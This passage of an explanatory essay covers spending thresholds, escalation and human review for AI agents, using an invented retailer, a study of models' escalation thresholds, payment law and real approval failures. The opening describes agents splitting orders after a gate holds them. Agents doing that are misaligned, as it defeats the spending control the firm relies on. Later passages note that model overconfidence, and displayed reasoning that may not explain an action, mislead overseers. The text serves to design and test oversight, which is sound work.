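An agent can also split a purchase without trying to avoid review. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that buys office supplies, also with a $200 limit, and a manager asks it for ten chairs at $180 each. If the agent works step by step and orders each chair separately, it spends $1,800 without review, though a single order for all ten would have gone to a person. Agents can also learn to split orders after a refusal. If the gate holds an order for three chairs, the agent may try ordering them one at a time because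 that completes the task.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, notes that a series of valid payments can exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. One remedy is to give each request from a manager an identifier and add up all purchases made under that identifier. The gate would then approve the first chair and hold the second, because their combined price of $360 is over the limit.

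Totals can still miss commitments that cost little at first. Suppose the office agent signs up for ten software subscriptions, each costing $150 a month with a one-year minimum. If the gate checks only the first payment, all ten pass, but the retailer owes $18,000. The gate should compare the full $1,800 cost of each contract with the limit.

Other commitments don't have a price. Thoughtworks points out that ten permitted purchases may make a firm dependent on one supplier or spread sensitive data across several services. It recommends that firms track exclusivity, renewal terms and switching costs as well as spending. Software can check some of this, for instance by escalating any new supplier or any contract longer than a month. Overreliance on one supplier is harder to define in a rule, so someone may need to review all the agent's purchases together every few months.

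### The objection that a threshold invites gaming

Evidence from cash deposits and procurement supports the view that fraudsters can use any fixed threshold to decide how much to claim. Removing the threshold wouldn't help much, because the retailer would have to review every refund, at $80,000 a month, or none of them. The retailer can instead make gaming the threshold less profitable in three ways, each with a drawback.

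Cumulative limits are the most effective because splitting a claim doesn't change its total. Splitting also leaves a pattern. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a paper on money laundering, says that banks' screening software easily catches structured deposits from their amounts and frequency. But cumulative limits can also delay honest customers' refunds. Someone who returns four $120 coats in a month would have to wait for the last refund, and a family sharing a card could reach the card's limit together. The retailer also has to store and link more personal data. An attacker might use up the daily cap to delay everyone else's refunds.

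Random review gives every small fraudulent claim a slight chance of being caught. If the retailer reviewed 5% of refunds below $200, it would do 950 more reviews a month, at a cost of $3,800. At the normal error rate, those reviews would stop only about $680 in wrong payments. They would also help the retailer estimate the error rate, but they would have to deter about 16 fraudulent $199 refunds a month to cover the remaining $3,120.

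Whether review deters fraud depends on what happens to the people it catches. A false claim has a 5% chance of review, and reviewers catch 80% of the false claims they see, so 4% of false claims fail. If the fraudster loses only that claim, the average gain falls from $199 to $191, which will deter almost nobody. If the retailer closes the account and checks every earlier claim, repeated fraud becomes much riskier, since the chance of getting 50 false claims past the reviewers is only about 13%. Someone who makes one false claim still has a 96% chance of success. The retailer could improve its odds of catching these claims at the same cost by reviewing more claims between $150 and $200 and fewer $20 ones.

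Keeping the threshold secret costs little money but doesn't work for long. Refunds below it arrive at once and those above it take longer, so a fraudster can find the threshold by making a few honest returns. If it is between $50 and $1,000, seven well-chosen returns would locate it to within $10. Secrecy also makes the service worse, because staff can't explain to a customer why a $210 refund takes two days when a $190 one was instant.

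Keeping the threshold out of the agent's instructions is still sensible, because the agent then can't reveal it to a customer or plan its purchases around it.

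## How a threshold states an institution's risk appetite

Even with cumulative limits and the break-even formula, the retailer still has to decide how much it is prepared to lose on wrong refunds in an ordinary month. If it accepts at most $12,000, that limit expresses its risk appetite and may rule out thresholds that the break-even formula would allow.

### From a board's statement to a limit on one refund

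The Financial Stability Board describes how a financial institution should turn a general statement of risk appetite into working limits. The board of directors approves the statement, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer translate it into targets and constraints for each line of business. The statement should include measures of loss that staff can divide among departments and add up again. It should also explain why the institution takes some risks and avoids others.

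At the invented retailer, the steps might be:

1. The board accepts up to $600,000 a year in losses from payment errors and fraud, in return for paying honest customers and suppliers quickly.
2. The finance director divides this sum among the firm's processes. The refund desk gets $144,000 a year, or $12,000 a month.
3. The owner of the refund process estimates the wrong payments at each possible threshold and chooses one that keeps them under $12,000.
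4. A developer enters that threshold in the gate.

The software stores only the final threshold, so somebody has to keep a record of the reasoning behind it. The Financial Stability Board warns against basing limits strictly on comparisons with peers. A competitor's $200 threshold may suit a better agent or a richer company.

Stating an appetite for AI risk in particular is harder. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consulting paper on AI in finance, argues that AI isn't a separate category of risk, because it mostly causes familiar losses faster and on a larger scale. The paper suggests adding measures to the existing categories, such as thresholds on autonomous actions and rates of error or escalation, and listing permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. The retailer therefore doesn't need a separate AI budget, and a wrong refund counts against the $600,000 whether an agent or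 a clerk paid it.

A monthly loss limit also accounts for volume, which the break-even formula leaves out. If the retailer's refund requests doubled, wrong payments with a $50 threshold would rise to $22,480 a month. To stay below $12,000 at the same error rate, the retailer would have to review nearly every refund. A growing firm might prefer to state the limit as a percentage of the money refunded (about 0.85% for the $12,000 limit). The total loss could then grow with the business, so the board would still need to check that the firm could afford it.

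### What the $12,000 limit costs

With its $200 threshold, the retailer makes $19,240 in wrong payments a month, which is over the limit. A $50 threshold would reduce them to $11,240, which is within the limit, but would raise the cost of reviews from $4,000 to $24,000. The retailer would spend $20,000 more to avoid $8,000 of loss, or $2.50 for every dollar saved. A threshold slightly above $50 might also meet the limit, but the retailer would still have to review about nine-tenths of the money refunded in amounts between $50 and $200.

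Paying this price could make sense if a wrong payment does harm beyond the amount lost, for example by attracting more fraud. Otherwise the board should look at the alternatives.

One option is to improve the agent. If its error rate fell from 2% to 1%, wrong payments at the $200 threshold would fall to $9,620 without extra reviews. The total monthly cost, including reviews, would be $13,620, compared with $35,240 for the present agent with a $50 threshold. The retailer could therefore spend up to $21,620 a month on the improvement before the lower threshold became the cheaper way to meet the limit. Avoided losses would cover the first $9,620 of that spending even if the board had set no limit.

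Even if reviewers caught every wrong payment they saw, the retailer would still lose $17,000 a month on refunds that never reach them.

The board could also accept a larger loss. If it chose $12,000 before anyone had worked out the cost of meeting that limit, $20,000 may better reflect the loss it is willing to accept. The Financial Stability Board allows a department's limit to rise while the institution's total stays the same, for example by using the unused part of another department's limit. If supplier payments regularly lose $8,000 a month less than their limit, the finance director could transfer that $8,000 of the limit to the refund desk.

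The board should probably pay for a better agent and accept a loss of about $20,000 a month until it is ready. It should lower the threshold to $50 only if the improvement fails and it still wants the $12,000 limit after seeing the cost. It shouldn't keep both the $12,000 limit in its policy and the $200 threshold in its gate, because the two are incompatible at a 2% error rate.

The board also needs to say whether $12,000 is an average or a ceiling. The $50 threshold leaves a margin of only $760, which a single wrong $2,000 refund would use up if it got past a reviewer. Even if errors were independent, the retailer would exceed $12,000 in more than a quarter of months. With the improved agent and a $200 threshold, it would do so in about one month in twenty. If the errors shared a cause, a bad month could be much worse, so the retailer also needs its cumulative limits.

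### Reading a threshold backwards

Many firms will have a threshold before they have a loss limit. The same arithmetic then works in reverse and shows how much loss the threshold's owner accepts. It also shows what the owner is willing to pay to avoid a dollar of loss. For a refund right at the threshold, that price is the $250 break-even amount divided by the threshold:

| Threshold in force | Wrong payments accepted each month | Review cost per dollar saved, at the threshold |
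|---|---|---|
| None | $28,200 | No reviews |
| $1,000 | $25,000 | $0.25 |
| $200 | $19,240 | $1.25 |
| $50 | $11,240 | $5.00 |

With a $1,000 threshold, the retailer does not review a $999 refund, even though the review would cost only 25 cents for each dollar saved. With a $50 threshold, it pays $5 for each dollar saved on the smallest refunds it reviews. The $2.50 calculated earlier is lower because it is an average for all refunds between $50 and $200.

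These figures don't show why the manager chose the threshold. A manager who chose $1,000 because the team had time for only 100 reviews never decided that saving a dollar wasn't worth spending 25 cents, and may be surprised that the policy implies it. But the retailer loses the $25,000 whatever the manager's reason was. If the finance director shows the manager that figure and neither is willing to defend it, the threshold is wrong, but if both are, they have the start of a risk appetite statement.

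A firm that sets no threshold and lets the agent decide when to ask for help also accepts some level of loss, but that level depends on the model, and the firm has to run tests to find out what it is.

### Thresholds inside the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran such tests on eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted decisions people had already made, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check.

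Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model received a case and a hint about how reliable a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model then predicted the outcome. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. Nobody told it how bad a mistake or an escalation would be.

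By varying the reliability in the hint, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases. They call this its implicit threshold. Below that accuracy the model mostly escalates, and above it the model mostly acts. The last column below is a calculation for the invented retailer, with its $4 reviews and 80% catch rate. It gives the size of refund for which each model's threshold would be the cheapest one:

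| Model | Implicit threshold | Refund it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold can exceed 100% because it comes from a straight line fitted to the data. On that line, a model with such a threshold would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. The other six models would need much higher thresholds for the $900 sofa, where the threshold that minimizes cost is 99.4%.

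The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily than its smaller counterpart, so model size did not consistently predict caution.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. They compared this estimate with the model's real accuracy in 304 combinations of model and type of case, and found overconfidence in 201 (66%). Averages could hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high. Overconfidence also didn't necessarily mean a low threshold, since Mixtral 8x7B was among the most overconfident models and also one of the quickest to escalate.

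In the next test, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length before answering. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice between acting and escalating:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
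| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the cost made almost no difference until the model could also reason about that cost. Even in the best result in the table, about one decision in eight was wrong.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that used the accuracy in the hint to get the chance of error, multiplied that by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost every decision correctly at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which weren't in its training data.

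This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint supplied the accuracy figure, which is the hardest number to obtain. Without the hint, the trained model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the share was only 48% to 68%. The training had taught the model to multiply, which the retailer's gate can do in one line of code, and the retailer would still need an audit to measure the agent's error rate.

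The experiment has other limits. Every task was a choice between two answers with fixed costs, whereas a refund agent can also ask for a photograph or offer a partial refund. The models are small or old compared with the leading ones of late 2026, so their thresholds are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave. Newer models may well do the calculation better, but someone still has to tell them that the retailer pays $4 for a review and accepts $12,000 a month in losses, because no model can work out those figures from a customer's complaint.

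### What a stated number makes possible

Once the retailer has stated its threshold, it can change the model without changing the policy. If it had left escalation to the agent's judgement, a seemingly routine upgrade from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would have lowered the implicit threshold from 91% to 53%. Many refunds that used to reach a person would have gone out without review. With a $200 limit in the gate, a $210 refund goes to a reviewer under either model.

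The same applies when a firm has several agents. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Without a shared limit, each agent in effect applies its own risk appetite, and whether the customer gets the refund may depend on which agent acts last.

A stated limit also lets an auditor check whether it was followed, by searching the retailer's records for payments above $200 that have no approval. IMDA counts an action as unauthorised if, for example, the agent should have escalated it under company policy and didn't. If the policy is only "escalate when unsure", a breach is hard to prove.

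Ownership is also clearer. IBM Promontory recommends that each agent have a designated owner responsible for its permissions and performance. It assigns risk managers independent of that owner to define when a person must be involved, based on factors such as transaction value, effect on the customer and uncertainty. At the retailer, the refund manager could own the agent and the finance director could own the $200 limit, so the refund manager couldn't raise the limit just because the queue was long.

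Finally, people can settle a dispute about a number by checking it, whereas a dispute about whether the agent is "careful enough" has no such test. According to the Financial Stability Board, a risk appetite statement should give the board, risk managers and internal auditors a basis for challenging management's decisions. If the warehouse manager believes that 4% of refunds are wrong, not 2%, the two sides can inspect more returns and then recalculate the limit.

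### What a stated limit does in law

A stated limit makes it easier to show that an agent exceeded its authority. Under US payment law, however, the person who gave the agent access often still bears the loss.

Regulation E is the main rule for consumers' bank accounts and debit cards. Under the official commentary in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives another person a card and permission to use it is fully liable for the transfers if that person exceeds the permission, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. If the same rule applies to AI agents, a shopper whose agent spends $900 despite a $200 limit is liable for all $900.

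Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which leaves some room to argue that software is different. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, the matter is largely settled, and users who give their credentials to a human or an AI are responsible for what follows unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Responsibility is less clear when a criminal hijacks an agent, because the regulation protects consumers from transfers by someone who obtained their card or code through fraud.

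Credit cards give shoppers another way to recover the money. Under Regulation Z, shoppers can dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. In practice, according to the guide, the merchant then bears the loss. The retailer is therefore exposed to mistakes by its customers' agents as well as by its own.

Some banks are writing into their contracts that customers are responsible for what their AI agents do. Under new JPMorgan Chase terms, effective in January 2027, a customer who gives an AI agent access authorises everything it does, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. According to *Bankerna*, a report from the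 Swedish business news site Realtid, Wells Fargo customers are responsible even when the agent exceeds its mandate, and they must keep proof that they have withdrawn its authority. The report adds that such terms hold only as far as the law allows.

Because the retailer is a business, refunds its agent sends by bank transfer fall under different rules, in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted in nearly identical form. Under the New York version, in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment order binds the retailer if the retailer authorised it or is responsible for it under the law of agency. An unauthorised order also binds the retailer if the bank acted in good faith, followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed, and complied with any recorded instruction from the retailer restricting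 which orders the bank may accept.

Where the retailer writes down its limit can therefore affect who bears a loss. If the $200 limit exists only in the gate and a fault lets the agent send $900, the retailer will probably bear the loss, provided the bank followed the agreed procedure. If the retailer had also told the bank in writing, and in good time, to refuse transfers above $200 from the agent's account, a bank that paid the $900 anyway couldn't rely on the security-procedure rule. It might still argue that the agent had authority under agency law. To have this effect, the instruction must also be consistent with the retailer's existing agreement with the bank.

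A business can escape liability for some unauthorised payment orders even when the bank followed the security procedure. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, the business has to prove, among other things, that the order didn't come directly or indirectly from a person it had entrusted with certain duties. That would be hard to argue about an agent that the retailer had put in charge of payments.

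None of these rules decides whether the user can recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent. According to the guide on Mondaq, that depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that matches every instruction but leaves an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The user never mentioned connection times, so each side can claim that the instructions support its position. A sum of money is easier to prove, and the guide advises suppliers and merchants to define amount thresholds precisely and keep a retrievable record of what the user authorised. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* also predicts that disputes will depend on proof of what the user allowed, and warns companies that controls built around a person clicking "approve" may need redesigning for agents.

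This part of the law could change. At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). When a senator asked a nominee for a senior US Treasury post who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, the nominee declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Until the law is clearer, the retailer should include its $200 limit in its contract with the AI supplier and its instructions to the bank, as well as in the gate.

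### Uncertain estimates, harms without a price and small claims

One objection to explicit limits is that they look more precise than they are. The $19,240 loss at the $200 threshold depends on a 2% error rate. If that rate came from an audit that found four mistakes in 200 refunds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and the monthly loss from about $5,000 to $48,000. In that case, the board couldn't tell whether the retailer was meeting its $12,000 limit.

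This uncertainty is a good reason to report the range and run a larger audit, but a weaker reason to leave the limit unstated. A manager who sets a threshold by instinct relies on the same unknown error rate without showing how uncertain it is. If the retailer checked 2,000 refunds and found 40 mistakes, the range would narrow to about $14,000 to $26,000, and the board would know that the limit was too low for the present agent and threshold. The Financial Stability Board asks institutions to include their main assumptions in the statement, so the retailer should record the size of its audit next to the $12,000.

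Another objection is that a dollar limit leaves out harms that have no price. The agent could stay within $12,000 a month while wrongly accusing customers of fraud. A board that sees a satisfactory figure may stop asking about anything else. IBM Promontory points out that an autonomous system's failures tend to look intentional to customers and the public, so the damage to a firm's reputation may be far larger than the payment involved.

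The objection is right about any risk appetite that consists of a single number. But the Financial Stability Board expects a risk appetite statement to also cover risks that are hard to quantify, including reputation and conduct towards customers, and to set some boundary or indicator for each. The retailer could do this without putting a dollar value on an insult. It could ban its agent from accusing anyone of fraud, send every report of an injury to a person, and have the board examine any month with more than ten justified complaints about refusals.

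The hardest objection is that a value threshold can be unfair. Under the $200 threshold, a person reviews a claim for a sofa but not one for a kettle. Customers with little money probably make more of the small claims, and $40 may matter more to them than $900 does to someone else. IMDA warns that bias in a language model can lead to biased actions. If the agent refused valid claims more often when customers wrote in imperfect English, no one would review most of those refusals under a value threshold.

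Human attention isn't always an advantage. The customer who bought the kettle gets the money at once, while the one who bought the sofa waits for a reviewer who will almost always agree with the agent. Letting the model decide which cases to escalate wouldn't guarantee fairness either, since it might also treat customers differently.

But this reply helps only the customers whom the agent pays. Those it wrongly refuses need a way to reach a person, whatever the size of the claim. If 300 of them asked for a review each month, it would cost the retailer $1,200. Some customers won't ask, because they don't have the time or don't expect anyone to listen, so the retailer should also check a random sample of refusals and compare rates of wrongful refusal between groups of customers. Suppose the agent wrongly refused 6% of valid claims in imperfect English and 2% of the rest. In 400 valid claims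 from each group, the retailer would expect about 24 wrongful refusals in the first and eight in the second, a difference large enough to justify an investigation.

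## What the human review adds and where it fails

So far the retailer's calculations have assumed that reviewers catch 80% of wrong payments. The real catch rate depends on how long reviewers spend on each case, what information they have, and whether they judge the claim independently or start from the agent's conclusion.

Suppose the catch rate is really 20%. If a review still costs $4, the break-even refund rises from $250 to $1,000. At the $200 threshold, reviews would cost $4,000 a month and stop only $2,240 in wrong payments. The retailer would lose less money with no review. An auditor might not notice, because the logs would still record a person's approval for every refund above $200.

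### How a few more cases fill the queue

The $200 threshold sends 1,000 refunds a month to review, or 50 per working day. Suppose the refund team has time for 55 careful reviews a day. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to a decision:

```
average time = 1 / (daily capacity − daily arrivals)
             = 1 / (55 − 50)
             = 0.2 working days
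```

That is just over an hour and a half. The time rises steeply as arrivals approach capacity:

| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 days |
| 52 | 0.33 days |
| 54 | 1 day |
| 55 or more | No stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

If a team can review 55 refund cases a day, an 8% increase from 50 cases to 54 makes customers wait five times as long. Refunds arrive unevenly, and a team with room for five extra cases a day recovers from a busy morning much sooner than a team with room for one.

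The formula assumes a single server, so it treats the whole team as one fast reviewer who takes cases one at a time. It also assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely. If five people shared the queue, the average time at 50 cases would be about 0.25 days instead of 0.2. If every review took exactly the same time, the average would be about 0.1 days. Either way, it would still rise steeply near 55 cases.

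A $50 threshold would send the team 300 cases a day. At five minutes each, the team's 55 reviews take about four and a half hours, so clearing 300 in the same time would leave 55 seconds per case. If the catch rate then fell to 20%, the retailer would make $23,960 in wrong payments a month, $4,720 more than the $19,240 at the $200 threshold. The hurried reviewers would have to catch about 42% of wrong payments to match the $200 result. AWS similarly warns that sending every agent action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals.

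### Experiments with planted errors

Besides missing errors under time pressure, reviewers also miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. Several recent experiments have measured how often people let an AI system's mistakes through.

The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is the closest to a refund desk. Eighty volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent that handled email, shared documents and purchases. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke a restriction that the agent's user had set. The researchers compared four approval screens, with 20 people using each:

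| What the screen showed | Violations caught, out of 120 | Legitimate actions refused, out of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 54 | 10 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 68 | 12 | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 81 | 15 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 91 | 17 | 33 seconds |

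The catch rate was 45% with the simplest screen and 76% with the best one. At those rates, the retailer's break-even would be $444 and $264 respectively. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate actions. At the rates for the best screen, 1,000 refund reviews would stop about 15 wrong payments and reject 139 valid claims, which would be worse than having no review. But those rates probably don't transfer to a refund desk. Half of the actions in the experiment were violations, so refusing was often right, while only 2% of the retailer's refunds are wrong. Reviewers who rarely see an error would probably refuse fewer valid claims and also miss more bad ones.

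Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people with at least basic programming skills. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, two of which contained a planted error that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

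The reviewers were also poor judges of whether they had caught the error. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a retailer learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Time was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the error, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught more. Skill in the task also mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the planted errors and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By analogy, the retailer might want reviewers who know its products and returns policy well, even if they know little about AI.

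Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one where the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but the retailer's reviewers have longer gaps between errors, with an average of 49 valid refunds for every wrong one.

An interface that speeds up human review may not make it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work let people find errors sooner and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

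The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence for bias was much weaker when specialists did work resembling their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Refund staff may therefore do better than online workers, provided they have the time and a reason to care about the result. An 80% catch rate is possible, but the retailer shouldn't rely on it without testing it.

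### Three approvals of one mistake

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan.

According to the federal district court's opinion of February 2021, the payment had passed a three-person check. One contractor employee entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager at the bank approved it. The bank's software required them to enter the interest payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required filling in three fields, but they filled in only one, and all three people believed this was enough.

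The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank. But the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning would have appeared even if they had filled in every field correctly. It also didn't make the amount obvious.

If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they miss only 0.8%. But if they share a mistaken belief, the second and third reviewers will miss the same errors it causes the first to miss. A useful third check at Citibank would have been to compare the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due, because the reviewer could do that without understanding the three fields. Similarly, a second approver for the $900 sofa adds little by reading the agent's summary and the first reviewer's note. The approver could check the warehouse record or call the customer instead.

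Three people had approved the payment, but Citibank still spent two years in litigation over it. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the district court ruled that they could. The appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, almost a year after the oral arguments (*2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022).

### Warnings and hard blocks

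Citigroup had another approval failure on 2 May 2022, in its London trading business. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of control in the order system. A hard block stops a trade, and the trader can't override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. They all appeared in one window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader could override the soft blocks without reading them all.

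The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader then overrode every soft warning, but the hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, for confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK". That figure was more than 3,000 times the intended order, so even a prominent and accurate number doesn't guarantee that the person approving it will notice a mistake.

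Further automatic controls suspended most of the remaining orders. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013. The London desk had none, though it did have a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket. The mistaken order contained 349 stocks, at an average of about $1.3 billion each, so much of it could pass that limit. A $200 refund threshold has the same weakness, because 1,000 refunds of $199 would all pass it. The firm later cut the per-stock limit to $250 million.

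The people monitoring trades didn't catch the error either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team first emailed about the problem roughly 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The retailer's gate is a hard block for the agent, which can't release a refund on hold, but it works more like a soft block for the reviewer, who can send the money with one click. The retailer should set some hard blocks for reviewers too. For example, nobody should be able to refund more than the customer paid, and a reviewer with a $1,000 limit shouldn't be able to approve $9,000. A hard block will sometimes stop a legitimate payment, so a different person needs the authority to release it. Warnings are better kept for unusual cases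 and limited to one specific message, such as "this refund is ten times the item's price".

A rejection also has to stop the payment. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still allow the action. The retailer can check for this by rejecting a test refund and then trying to pay it.

### What a reviewer should see

The best screen in the approval experiment followed four principles, which the retailer could apply to the sofa like this:

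```
Rule:      "Refund in full if damage is reported within 30 days of delivery."
Payment:   $900 to the card used for the order
Effect:    Second damage claim on this account in 60 days.
           Total refunded would be $1,340.
Evidence:  Delivery record, two photographs, earlier claim  [open]
Missing:   No damage report from the courier
```

The reviewer sees the rule in its original wording, so they don't have to rely on memory. The payment details come from the retailer's own records, as they do in the gate. The effect shown is that of this refund together with relevant earlier events. The reviewer can also open the evidence behind each statement and see what is missing.

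This takes more work to build than a screen with the agent's conclusion and an "approve" button. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by checking only its output. The model judge that saw only the agent's final reply had the same problem.

A summary can also mislead the reviewer. If the software failed to link the earlier claim to this account, the reviewer might approve because the history looks clean. The experiment didn't test incorrect summaries, but it found that the best screen was no better than the chronological log for violations that depended on several earlier steps. People missed 7 of 30 with each.

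IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. It also warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not be the real explanation for its action. The retailer could hide the agent's reasoning and recommendation until the reviewer has looked at the evidence and made a first decision. That would take longer, so it might suit only the 100 refunds above $1,000, where a mistake would cost much more than the extra review time.

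### Override rates and planted tests

IMDA suggests tracking the override rate and response times to check whether review still works. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean they are approving everything. Short response times may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

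At the retailer, reviewers should stop 16 wrong payments in 1,000 reviews, an expected override rate of 1.6%. Someone who reviews 250 of those cases should reject about four. Rejecting none would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 50, so it is worth discussing with the reviewer. Response times should be compared between similar cases, because checking a return date may take 40 seconds and judging whether a customer damaged a table may take ten minutes.

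The override rate can't show on its own whether the agent is good or the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose reviewers reject 4 of the 1,000 refunds. Two very different situations could explain this, even if they never reject a valid claim:

| | Good agent, attentive reviewers | Weaker agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong refunds among 1,000 reviewed | 5 | 20 |
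| Refunds rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong refunds approved | 1 | 16 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |

Both retailers have an override rate of 0.4%, but the first loses about $560 a month on wrong refunds that reviewers approve, while the second loses about $8,960.

The last row distinguishes the two cases. A planted test is an invented refund request containing a deliberate error, which the retailer puts in the review queue among the real requests. Since the retailer knows which requests contain planted errors, it can measure the catch rate directly. It can then estimate the agent's error rate on reviewed refunds by dividing the rate of justified rejections by the catch rate. This gives 0.4% / 0.8 = 0.5% in the first case and 0.4% / 0.2 = 2% in the second.

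*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct testing. Twenty tests a month cost the retailer only $80 in review time. They add one case per working day, which raises the average time to a decision from 0.2 to 0.25 days. One month's results can distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 20% one, but they can't measure the rate precisely. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. After five months at the same catch rate, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

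The tests have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If every planted error is a $5,000 refund for a $50 lamp, reviewers will catch them all and the retailer will learn nothing about misread dates or forged photographs. Errors found in past audits are a good source, though they won't include types of fraud that nobody has discovered. The retailer should also plant valid claims that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject honest customers. Tests must be marked so that the gate never pays one, but the reviewer's screen must not show which claims are tests.

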